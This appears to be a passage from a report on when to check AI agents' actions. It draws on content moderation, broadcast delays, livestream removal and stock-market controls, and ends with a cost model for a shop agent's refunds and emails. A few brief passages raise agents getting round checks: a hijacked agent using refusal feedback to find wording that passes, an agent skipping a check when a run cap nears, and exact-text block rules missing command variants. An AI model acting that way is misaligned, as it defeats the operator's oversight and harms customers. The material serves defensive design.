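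Even 6.4 percent may be too high, because the researchers counted offensive replies with the same classifier that triggered the prompts. If a disguised swear word lowered a reply's score below the threshold, the reply counted as an improvement, even though readers could still recognise the word.

The prompt also had some effect on later behaviour, with 12.9 percent fewer people in the prompted group going on to write a fifth reply that qualified for a prompt. But people paid less attention to the prompt each time they saw it, cancelling 11 percent of replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. Katsaros and colleagues followed the same users from one prompt to the next, so this is stronger evidence of fatigue than Anthropic's test of Claude Code's approval prompts, which compared different people. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time.

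### Holding back a live broadcast

Television and radio stations often delay a live broadcast by a few seconds so that an operator can bleep out a word or cut away before the audience hears it. The delay moves the commit point later, as do the buffers that hold back a model's text.

The US broadcasting regulator, the FCC, ruled in 2004 that broadcasters who aired a singer swearing during the live Golden Globe Awards could easily have avoided the violation by delaying the programme long enough to bleep the word.

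A broadcast delay has not always kept swearing off the air. Fox had a five-second delay during the 2003 Billboard Music Awards. According to the FCC's *Complaints Regarding Various Television Broadcasts* (2006), the network blocked one expression in a presenter's remarks, but two swear words in her next sentences reached the audience. The same order describes a live interview on a CBS morning show in which a guest swore. The interviewer said on air that there was a delay and that she hoped her colleagues had been ready, but the word was broadcast.

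A delay also has to cover the part of the broadcast that causes the problem. At the 2004 Super Bowl, CBS delayed the sound by five seconds but not the picture, so the operators could not use the delay to block an image. When a performer tore Janet Jackson's costume, her bare breast was on screen for nine-sixteenths of a second, according to the court opinion in *CBS Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission*.

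A longer delay gives the operator more time but costs more. In its commentary on the Golden Globe ruling, the European Audiovisual Observatory put the cost of the technology for a five-minute delay at hundreds of thousands of dollars per station.

### The Christchurch live stream

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook Live for 17 minutes. According to *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), by Facebook's deputy general counsel, fewer than 200 people watched it live, and none of them reported it. The first report came 12 minutes after the stream ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of a police request, by which time it had about 4,000 views. The police told ABC News they had contacted the company at 2:29 p.m., 48 minutes after the first emergency call.

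Facebook's automatic detection had 17 minutes to stop the stream but didn't recognise the footage. In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Guy Rosen, then a vice president at the company, gave two reasons. The system would have needed many examples of this kind of video, but such attacks are rare. It also has to distinguish real shootings from harmless video that looks similar. If it flagged thousands of video game streams, reviewers could miss a real attack.

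User reports didn't make up for this. Facebook gave priority to reports about live streams, and to reports of suicide in streams that had recently ended. The first report about the Christchurch video came after the stream had ended and didn't mention suicide, so it went through a slower procedure.

Some people asked why Facebook didn't delay live streams as television stations do. Rosen answered that there were millions of live broadcasts a day, and that a delay would slow down reports from viewers. When a platform relies on viewers to detect problems, a one-minute delay postpones both the harm and the reports by one minute, so the platform gains no time to act. A delay helps only if a person or a program examines the video before the audience does.

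Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, conceded that a delay might have reduced the number of views. But he said in an interview, reported in CNN's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Facebook Won’t Delay Livestreams After New Zealand Massacre*, that a delay would break live streaming for everyone else, because people use it to talk with their viewers.

Removing the original video didn't stop the footage from spreading. Before Facebook knew about the stream, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. Facebook computed a digital fingerprint of the original so its software could recognize copies in new uploads. In the first 24 hours, the company blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 others after they appeared.

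Once Facebook had identified the original, it could check later copies before anyone saw them. About 80 percent of the copies it found never appeared on the site. We don't know how many copies it missed, or how many people watched the 300,000 it removed later.

The fingerprint didn't match every copy. Some people edited the video to avoid detection, while others changed it by accident when they filmed a television or recorded their screen. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and had to add software that matched the soundtrack instead of the picture.

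Ending a livestream quickly limits its live audience, but a single recording is enough for the video to spread. In May 2022, a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and streamed the attack on Twitch, a live video site. According to *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a report by the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, the stream lasted less than two minutes and had at most 28 viewers. Millions of people still saw the footage on other platforms.

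### A model of removal after posting

The effect of a late removal depends on how much of the spread is still to come. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, model a discussion in which each post triggers further posts at a rate that starts high and falls as people lose interest.

The model describes a harmful post by two numbers. Its potential harm, *n*, is the average number of further harmful posts that it triggers directly if nobody removes it. Its half-life is the time by which half of those direct posts have appeared. Each of them triggers *n* more on average, and so on. If *n* is less than 1, the chain eventually dies out, and the expected total, including the first post, is

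1 + *n* + *n*² + … = 1 / (1 − *n*)

Suppose the platform removes the post after a time *Δ*. The post has then triggered only

*n_Δ* = *n* × [1 − (*c* / (*c* + *Δ*))^*θ*]

further posts directly. Here *c* is a short initial waiting time, which the researchers set to 30 seconds, and *θ* controls how quickly interest fades. It follows from the half-life, which equals *c* × (2^(1/*θ*) − 1). The model assumes that the platform also removes each of the triggered posts after the same delay. The share of harm averted is then

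1 − (1 − *n*) / (1 − *n_Δ*)

For example, take two harmful posts, each with a potential harm of 0.75. Without removal, each leads to an average of 4 harmful posts in total. One has a half-life of 24 minutes, which the researchers cite for Twitter, and the other 8.8 days, their figure for YouTube. The platform removes both after 24 hours.

| | Half-life of 24 minutes | Half-life of 8.8 days |
|---|---|---|
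| *θ* | 0.178 | 0.068 |
| Share of direct posts still to come at removal | 24% | 58% |
| Posts triggered directly before removal | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Total posts, including the first | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Harm averted | 42% | 64% |

Removal helps more for the slow post, as expected. It also helps a surprising amount for the fast one, even though 24 hours is 60 half-lives. In this model, interest falls quickly at first but then very slowly, so a post keeps attracting a few reactions for a long time. The result depends heavily on these late reactions. If the number of posts still to come instead halved every 24 minutes, almost none would be left after a day, and removal would avert almost nothing.

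Schneider and Rizoiu estimated potential harm and half-life for Twitter posts from the second half of 2022. The typical potential harm was 0.75 for posts with the hashtag #climatescam and 0.44 for posts with #americafirst. Removal after 24 hours would have averted about 29 percent of the harm for the first hashtag and 13 percent for the second, even though #climatescam posts had the shorter half-life. Preventing a post also prevents everything it would have led to, so removal has more effect when posts spread more. The researchers therefore suggest that people who flag content concentrate on the posts with the highest potential harm.

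These percentages are predictions. The study didn't observe what happened after real removals, and it assumed that harmful and harmless posts on a topic spread in the same way.

### When removal takes weeks

Real removals often take much longer than a day. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined decisions from 2024 in a public database set up under the EU's Digital Services Act. They estimated that illegal content stayed up for an average of 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube before it was removed.

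These averages mix very different cases. Most of YouTube's decisions concerned copyright, and its estimated delay for hate speech was 12 days. The figures also cover only content that the platforms formally classified as illegal. More than 99 percent of the decisions in the database instead cite a platform's own rules.

Much of the delay probably occurs before anyone notices the content. Most of the platforms report that they typically act within 24 hours of a notification, but a deadline that starts with the notification can't shorten the time before it. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to remove illegal content "expeditiously", without setting a fixed number of hours.

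Truong and colleagues then simulated the effect of different delays on about 10,000 accounts, connected by a follower network taken from Twitter. The simulated users write posts and share other people's, favoring posts that are appealing, recent and popular. When the platform removes an illegal post, it disappears from every user's feed.

Removal cut the spread of illegal content by 95 to 100 percent when the average delay was less than nine hours. Views and the number of people reached fell by only about 60 percent when the average delay was one day. Beyond 46 days, removal made almost no difference to how much illegal content was in circulation.

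The simulation is consistent with the finding that removal after 24 hours can still help. At a delay of one day, it gives a larger benefit than the 13 to 29 percent that Schneider and Rizoiu estimated for the two hashtags. Different assumptions explain much of the gap. In the simulation, one day is the average delay, and about 63 percent of illegal posts have been removed by then, while the other model leaves every post up for the full 24 hours. When the simulation removes a post, it deletes all the shares at once, whereas each triggered post in the other model stays up for its own 24 hours. The studies also measure different outcomes, views in one and new posts in the other.

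The formula and the simulation disagree mainly about long delays. According to the formula above, removing the post with the 24-minute half-life after 46 days would still avert about 27 percent of the harm. In the simulation, removing a post that late has almost no benefit, probably because the simulated users prefer recent posts, so an old one would spread little further anyway. Neither study checked its predictions against the effects of actual removals.

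Faster removal also gives reviewers less time to judge whether a post is illegal. Truong and colleagues warn that strict deadlines, backed by fines, could push platforms to delete lawful posts. They suggest removing only obvious cases immediately. For the rest, a platform could show the post to fewer people until a reviewer decides, which limits the damage from wrongly removing a post or wrongly leaving it up.

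### What carries over to agents

An agent's mistake can spread much as a post does. In the kettle example, the false note about a supplier's prices could end up in a summary that other agents copy. The longer the note stays, the more entries the shop has to find.

The shop would have to measure how often agents reuse such notes before it could apply the half-life formula to this. It also couldn't assume that *n* is less than 1, because agents may consult a note in shared memory for as long as it exists, whereas people lose interest in a post. If each false entry leads to one or more others on average, the number of false entries keeps growing until somebody intervenes.

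Copies are a problem with agents too. If an agent publishes a secret access key, somebody may save it before the operator deletes the page. Unlike Facebook, the operator can make every copy useless, including those nobody has found, by cancelling the key. The operator can't do the same if the agent publishes a customer's home address.

When a review finds that an agent has run a damaging command, the operator can add a rule that blocks the command before it runs again, much as Facebook did with its fingerprint. But a rule that matches the exact text will miss variants, as the fingerprint did, and an agent can write the same command in many ways without trying to hide it. The rule should therefore test what the command would do, where the harness can determine that.

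The results from Post Guidance are relevant to what an agent should be told after a refusal. Written feedback can help an agent correct ordinary mistakes, but if hidden instructions in a web page have taken control of it, the same feedback may help it find wording that passes. An operator could test this by giving reasons for refusals in a random half of runs and having reviewers count the harmful actions that got through in each half.

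Other findings depend on a platform's posts coming from many independent people. Facebook couldn't stop strangers from editing and uploading the Christchurch video again. An operator controls the harness, so it can block a type of action in all of its agents' runs at once. But those runs often use the same model and instructions, so a fault found in one may already have occurred in hundreds of others. The Twitter prompt worked by giving people time to cool down, so there is no reason to expect a language model to cancel at the same 9 percent rate.

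The largest difference is in how the harm occurs. An offensive post does most of its harm when people read it, so removing it late matters little if no one has seen it yet. An overpayment costs the shop money as soon as the payment system records it, whether or not anyone sees it. The shop therefore can't use half-lives or view counts to decide how quickly it must catch a wrong refund. These measures are more relevant when an agent publishes something, but even then a small audience can mean serious harm. An agent that sends a customer's address to a violent former partner endangers the customer even if no one else reads the message.

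## What trading controls show about timing

A stock order is more like an agent's payment than a social media post is. The loss can occur as soon as the trade goes through, and a faulty program can make thousands of trades before anyone notices. US stock markets therefore have controls before, during and after trading. Brokers, the firms that send orders to an exchange, have to reject faulty orders before sending them. Exchanges restrict or halt trading when prices move too far, and they can later cancel some trades made at obviously wrong prices.

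### Limits before an order leaves the broker

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls designed to reject orders that would put a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit, orders with a price or size outside a set range, and orders that appear to duplicate an earlier one.

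The price and size limits must apply to single orders or to all orders over a short period, so that many small orders can't add up to a large mistake. The shop's equivalent would be a cap on each refund, a cap on the total refunded per hour, and a rule against refunding the same order twice.

The rule lets each broker set its own limits, but the broker must keep the financial limits under its direct control, review them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify them. High-speed trading firms are not exempt, and according to SEC staff guidance, the rule covers even the price quotes that professional traders post all day. Not every broker complies, and FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that supervises US brokers, still lists missing order limits and capital thresholds among its inspectors' findings.

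### Price bands and circuit breakers

During the day, each stock has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the band is 5 percent either way for the largest companies and 10 percent for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands, and some bands double near the close. Exchanges may not execute a trade outside the band. If the stock's quoted price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

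A band is more selective than a halt because it blocks only the badly priced trades and lets the rest continue. The LULD Plan's operators concluded in the *LULD 2025 Annual Report* that the bands' percentages needed no adjustment. The bands at first applied only in regular trading hours, but the operators expected to extend them to overnight trading on 6 December 2026.

Circuit breakers halt the whole market when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. The table gives the current rules, as described in *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

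| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

The 7 and 13 percent halts can each happen only once a day. Software checks the index every second.

Regulators and exchanges have spent decades adjusting these thresholds. The first circuit breakers followed the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell 22.6 percent in a day. By 1997 the first trigger was a fall of 350 points, which the market reached on 27 October after losing only 4.5 percent. SEC staff later found little evidence that the market had needed a halt. The exchanges then raised the triggers to 10, 20 and 30 percent. In May 2010 the Dow fell about 9 percent and rebounded within minutes without setting off any of them, and some shares traded at one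 cent. The present thresholds, from 2012, are a compromise between halting trading too readily, as in 1997, and failing to halt it when needed, as in 2010.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost control of the program that sent its orders to the exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers in the preceding days but missed the last one, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried a marker that activated this old code.

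The old code split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough. But in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop, and it hadn't tested the old code since, so the server kept sending orders. From 212 small customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

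Knight had pre-trade checks, but they ran before orders reached the faulty program. Nothing compared the orders leaving the program with the orders that had entered it, although another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete. The program had a price limit, but the limit didn't apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but it hadn't connected the limit to the software that sent orders, so the limit didn't stop them. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million within the first second, and even a $100 million limit would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds if it had been connected to that software.

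Senior employees noticed the account growing soon after the market opened, but the staff's monitoring screen showed trades only after they had happened. It didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. People had to recognise the problem and find its source while the program kept trading.

Knight's staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This made matters worse by activating the old code on those servers too. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting the program first would have stopped the losses from growing, whatever the cause.

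Knight might have caught the fault before any trade took place. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the program and the old code. Nobody acted on the emails, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't generally read them.

The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't ask whether other systems could send faulty orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the charges over the August 2012 incident, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

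### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Citigroup's error in London ten years later began with a person instead of a program. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

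A price feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed a value of −58,000,000. The trader was expecting to see 58 million, so they missed the mistake and continued. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

Citigroup's order-entry software had hard blocks, which stopped an order and couldn't be overridden, and soft blocks, which only gave a warning. At 08:56 the software displayed 711 warnings in one window, with 18 lines visible at a time. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's other main financial regulator, 65 of them were hard blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling through the list. A final window showed that the remaining orders totalled about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

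The next system, a trading algorithm, divided each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. It began selling at 08:56:40. Other automatic controls then suspended many of the orders, for example because a share's price had moved too far.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248bn |
| Refused by the trading system | 7 | $7bn |
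| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163bn |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Total in the basket, including $1.4bn sold | 349 | $444bn |

At 09:07 the trader looked at a risk report, saw a large and growing position in the wrong direction, and found the error. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the orders and succeeded at 09:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European markets had briefly fallen about 4 percent. The bank lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

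The controls and the slow algorithm held back 99.7 percent of the basket by value, but the remaining 0.3 percent was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. For an error this large, blocking most of an action may not be enough, and the software should also check whether the rest still makes sense. If hard blocks have just stopped more than half of a basket by value, the software could hold the rest until someone explains why.

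A single limit on the whole basket would have been simpler. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The FCA concluded that this limit would have prevented the incident. London had only a soft warning for basket totals above $100 million, and because price data was missing, the warning showed only that the software couldn't find the total. If software can't calculate the value of an action, it should block the action, since the missing data may be part of the fault.

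The trader had time to act because the algorithm spread the sales over a day, which moved most of their commit points to later in the day. If it had sent every order to the market at once, a cancellation 14 minutes later could have stopped only the orders that hadn't yet found a buyer.

Live monitoring didn't help. The usual team was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While the market was falling, the covering team asked colleagues and checked the news to find out why. A second team's software had filtered out most of the alerts. That team sent an email at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later.

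One of the automatic controls, which suspended an order when the share's price had moved 15 percent, was also too loose. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and hadn't reviewed it since. A threshold relaxed to avoid false alarms during an unusual period needs a review date.

### Four halts in March 2020

Knight and Citigroup each had to stop their own orders, but a circuit breaker halts trading for everyone. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the US market reached the 7 percent trigger four times. The Working Group, made up of representatives of the exchanges and FINRA with advisers from large trading and investment firms, reviewed all four halts.

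| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The halts worked mechanically. The exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Coordination with other markets was less smooth. The Chicago exchange that trades futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a later date, learned of each halt on a conference call and manually stopped trading about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts were traded in the gaps. Those trades stood, whereas the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades reported after the halts began.

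The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Prices fluctuated less from second to second once trading resumed, and there was no sign that buyers and sellers had left. The exchanges' own trade association, the World Federation of Exchanges, did a separate study. Its press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, also reports that, on average, prices stabilised and selling pressure eased after the halts.

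These findings are weaker than they look. A halt comes at one of the most volatile moments of the day, so trading would probably have calmed down afterwards anyway. Neither review could show what would have happened on the four days without a halt. The index also fell further after every halt, although that may have been a correct response to the news. Both reviews came from organisations that run the halts or represent those who do.

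The evidence is better on the narrower question of whether a market can stop and restart in an orderly way. The market did so four times in eight trading days. The Working Group found that stocks reopened fastest on 18 March, when all of them had been trading normally before the halt and brokers had already been through three halts.

### The rush before a halt

Traders who see a halt coming may sell early because they fear being locked in, and this may push the price towards the trigger. Economists call this the magnet effect.

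*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how this can happen even if every trader is rational. Some investors in the model hold more shares than others because they are more optimistic or more willing to take risks, and they may have borrowed to do so. They can normally sell a little whenever prices fall, but a halt prevents this, which makes a large position more dangerous.

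Suppose an investor has $50 and borrows another $50 to buy $100 of shares. If the shares fall by 10 percent and trading continues, the investor can sell some and repay part of the loan. If trading stops and the shares are worth $45 when it resumes, the investor has lost the original $50 and still owes $5 after selling them. The investor is therefore safer reducing the loan before the halt.

The buyers of those shares are more cautious and will also be unable to sell during the halt, so they will pay only a lower price. As the trigger approaches, the market price moves towards what these buyers think the shares are worth. Other investors anticipate this and pay less even earlier. In the model, a circuit breaker therefore lowers prices, makes them more volatile, and makes the market more likely to reach the trigger. This last effect gets stronger as the price gets closer to the trigger.

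The result depends on how long investors expect to be unable to trade. In the basic model, trading stops for the rest of the day. A halt of only 15 minutes gives a borrower much less reason to sell in advance.

China's experience in January 2016 seems to fit the model. Its new circuit breaker halted trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies fell 5 percent, and ended trading for the day if the fall reached 7 percent. The market hit both triggers on 4 January, the rule's first day in use, and again on 7 January, when the whole trading day lasted less than half an hour. On both days, the fall reached 7 percent within minutes of trading resuming. The authorities suspended the rule on the evening of 7 January, after four days of trading.

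With only two percentage points between the triggers, anyone who still held shares when trading resumed had to sell at once or risk being locked in until the next day. But investors had other reasons to sell. The Chinese currency was falling, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Prices also fell further later that month, with no circuit breaker in place. It is therefore unclear from these events how much of the fall the rule caused.

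The US circuit breakers used in October 1997 had a similar design. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m. after the first halt, and the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, setting off the second trigger, which closed the market for the day. According to the Working Group, the industry came to believe that the threat of an early close, the low triggers and the small gap between them may have added to the selling.

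Studies of single stocks have produced different results. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange accelerated as they neared the daily upper limit, with only weak evidence of this near the lower limit. Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found no such effect in Spain, where reaching a limit triggered a short auction instead of blocking further price moves for the day.

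In 2016, an advisory committee to the SEC cited China when it suggested raising the first US trigger to 10 percent. The Working Group disagreed after March 2020. The index fell 6.07 percent on 11 March without reaching the 7 percent trigger, and 12.18 percent on 16 March without reaching the 13 percent trigger. On the other three days with halts, it fell well past 7 percent, so the trigger didn't seem to determine where prices settled.

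This is useful evidence against a strong magnet effect, but it comes from only four days and doesn't directly test whether selling sped up before the trigger. On three of those days, the halt came within six minutes of the opening, after futures had hit their own limit overnight, so there was little trading before the halt to examine. The Working Group drew no conclusion about the 20 percent trigger, for which the model predicts the strongest effect. That trigger ends trading for the day, and the market has never reached it since the current rules began.

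### Cancelling trades afterwards

An exchange can cancel a trade after it has gone through by declaring it "clearly erroneous". This is possible partly because US share trades settle on the next business day, so if the exchange acts within the hour, the money and shares normally haven't moved yet.

Canceling a trade can hurt the other party, who may already have relied on it. Suppose a faulty program sells 1,000 shares at $10 when they normally cost $20. The buyer resells them at $19, for a profit of $9,000. If the exchange cancels only the first trade, the buyer has sold 1,000 shares without owning any and has to buy replacements at $20. The profit becomes a loss of $1,000, although the buyer did nothing wrong. If the exchange cancels the second trade too, the problem passes to whoever bought the shares at $19.

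The rules limit this problem by leaving little time or discretion. A trader generally must ask for a review within 30 minutes. Under Nasdaq's rule, an official may consider a request up to 60 minutes after the trade, but only for extreme prices, such as one that differs from the reference price by more than three times the normal threshold. For trades outside regular hours, the threshold is 20 percent for shares priced up to $25, 10 percent for those above $25 and up to $50, and 6 percent for those above $50.

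If an event affects twenty or more stocks within five minutes, FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* raises the threshold to 30 percent. Under the same rule, the losing party may not be able to appeal if so many trades are affected that the market needs an immediate and final answer.

Before 2010, exchanges had more freedom to decide which trades to cancel. After the crash in May 2010, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60 percent away from earlier prices. They chose that figure afterward, so someone who bought a share during the crash couldn't have known whether the trade would stand. The SEC approved stricter criteria four months later.

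These criteria determined who paid for Knight's mistake. Most of its trades were within the 30 percent threshold, and the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight had to bear the loss on the rest, and the people who had traded with it kept their favorable prices. Some other investors got worse prices than they would have without Knight's orders, and nobody cancelled those trades to compensate them.

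Since October 2022, exchanges have relied even less on cancellation. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022) let one exchange treat almost every trade inside a stock's price band as final during regular hours, and others followed. Exchanges can still review a trade in a few cases, such as when an exchange's own fault allowed it outside the band, when it occurred after a halt had begun, or when the reference price was wrong.

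Nasdaq explained the change in a notice published by the SEC (2022), saying that the bands could be considered the better protection because they prevent bad trades. Traders also no longer have to wonder whether a trade inside the bands will be cancelled. Nasdaq kept cancellation for trades before and after regular hours because the bands didn't apply then. The rules are still changing, and the SEC (2026) lists a further amendment by another exchange, NYSE Arca, in September 2026.

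The exchanges had used both methods side by side for nearly a decade before they made this choice. Their decision is some of the strongest practical evidence for checking before the commit point, at least where a simple numerical test can detect the error.

### Where the comparison with agents holds

Agents and trading programs can both do damage faster than people can react. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and Knight probably exceeded its $2 million limit in one second. In both cases, a person watching a screen could only have limited further damage.

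Numerical limits also carry over well to AI agents. The shop can cap the value of each refund, the total refunded per hour and the number of emails without relying on a model's judgment. Knight's case shows that these limits must come after the last program that can multiply a request, immediately before the payment system, and must block the request instead of reporting it. Citigroup's case shows that the whole batch needs a cap as well as each item.

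The comparison is weaker for actions that aren't mainly about numbers. A share has a recent market price, so software can recognise an absurd trade without knowing the trader's intentions. An email has no similar benchmark, so a message that reveals a customer's address can be of ordinary length, go to a single recipient and stay within every numerical limit.

Agents might show something like the magnet effect. An agent that learns it has three tool calls left before a cap ends its run might skip a check and go straight to the refund. The trading studies can't show whether this happens, because a language model has no money at stake and may respond differently from an investor. An operator could test it by telling the agent about the cap in a random half of runs and comparing the last few steps of those runs with the rest.

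An exchange can also stop every buyer and seller of a share at once, so nobody can take advantage of the others during the pause. When the shop stops its agent, the agent may leave a task half finished while the customers, the courier and the payment company carry on. No central body can freeze them all or decide which of their transactions to cancel.

Most harm in a market can be measured in money. Knight could sell its unwanted shares and calculate what the error had cost. Because most of its trades stood, Knight bore most of the loss, and it was also the firm that could have prevented the error. That gives other brokers a reason to pay for better limits. By contrast, if a shop's agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, the customer bears most of the harm, and a refund can't undo the disclosure.

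## Choosing the timing for each kind of action

A shop can decide when to check its agent's actions by comparing how much money each timing would cost. Each timing has four costs: running the check, false alarms, harm the check misses, and harm it catches too late to prevent. The cheapest timing may differ between actions, such as issuing a refund and sending an email.

### The expected cost of a check

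For a given kind of action, let *p* be the probability that the action is harmful, and *H* the average harm in dollars if nobody ever intervenes. The other quantities depend on when someone intervenes.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *K* | Cost of checking one action, including the delay |
| *f* | False positive rate |
| *F* | Cost of one false alarm |
| *m* | Miss rate |
| *s* | Share of the harm done before the check takes effect |
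| *r* | Share of that harm the operator can recover afterwards, net of the cost of recovering it |

The expected cost per action is

*C* = *K* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F* + *p* × *m* × *H* + *p* × (1 − *m*) × *s* × (1 − *r*) × *H*

The four terms are the four costs above, in the same order. Missed harm counts in full because nobody knows to repair it. A later check usually has a lower *m* because it has more evidence, but it also has a higher *s*.

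A pre-action check that blocks has *s* = 0, so it averts a share 1 − *m*₁ of the harm. A review after the action has *s* = 1 and averts only (1 − *m*₂) × *r*, the part that it both detects and recovers. The pre-action check is cheaper overall when

*p* × *H* × [(1 − *m*₁) − (1 − *m*₂) × *r*] > the extra it costs in checking and false alarms

If none of the harm can be reversed, *r* is 0 and the late review averts no harm, however accurate it is. If all of it can be reversed, the review averts more harm than the pre-action check whenever it misses fewer harmful actions. Suppose the pre-action check catches 80 percent of harmful actions and the review catches 95 percent. The pre-action check then averts more harm only if the shop can reverse less than 84 percent of the harm (0.80 / 0.95).

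An interruption partway through a task falls between the two. If the agent would make the same mistake in 300 refunds and the harness stops it after 30, *s* is 0.1. For a chat reply that appears as the model writes it, *s* depends on how much the customer has read.

### The lookup, the refund and the email

Suppose the shop can check each action before it runs, immediately afterwards, or the next morning. Stopping an action midway would prevent no extra harm here, so it isn't a separate option. All the numbers below are assumptions chosen to show the method.

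| Timing | Cost per check | False positive rate | Cost per false alarm | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | $0.02 | 5% | $3 | 20% |
| Right after the action | $0.02 | 3% | $3 | 10% |
| The next morning | $0.01 | 2% | $1 | 5% |

A false alarm costs less the next morning because no customer is waiting.

Of every 1,000 lookups, 10 open the wrong order, and each causes an average of $50 of harm through later steps. A check right after the lookup comes before those steps, so *s* is 0. By the next morning, all the harm has happened, and the shop can recover 30 percent of it. Of every 1,000 refunds, 20 are too large, by an average of $40, and the shop can recover 80 percent of the excess. Of every 1,000 emails, 5 reveal a customer's details to a stranger. The shop estimates the harm at $1,000 per email, including the harm to the customer, and a prompt warning to that customer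 can avert 10 percent of it.

The table gives the expected cost per 1,000 actions, treating each kind of action as if the shop didn't check the others.

| Action | No check | Before the action | Right after | The next morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | $500 | $269 | **$159** | $387 |
| Refund | $800 | $327 | $332 | **$222** |
| Email | $5,000 | **$1,169** | $4,660 | $4,555 |

For refunds, the morning review costs $10 to run and about $20 in false alarms. It misses one overpayment, which costs $40, and fails to recover $152 from the 19 it catches. The pre-action check catches overpayments before the money is sent, so none of that money has to be recovered. But it also stops 49 proper refunds, which costs $147, and misses four overpayments, which costs $160.

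The best time to check the lookup is right after it runs, when the harness can compare the record with the customer's name and nothing has gone out yet. This check would be worth less if checks on the refund and the email already prevented most of the harm from a wrong lookup. If the remaining harm were below about $13 per wrong lookup, the shop would do better to check lookups in the morning instead.

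The decision for email is the most robust of the three. Checking before sending is the cheapest option as long as the average harm is above about $42, so the shop's $1,000 figure could be more than 20 times too high without changing the decision.

The result for refunds is sensitive to these assumptions. If any one of them changes enough while the others stay fixed, the pre-action check becomes cheaper than the morning review.

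| Assumption | Value used | A pre-action check is cheaper if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an overpayment the shop recovers | 80% | below 66% |
| Average overpayment | $40 | above $172 |
| Share of refunds that are too large | 2% | above 8% |
| False positive rate before the action | 5% | below 1.4% |
| Cost of a false alarm before the action | $3 | below $0.85 |

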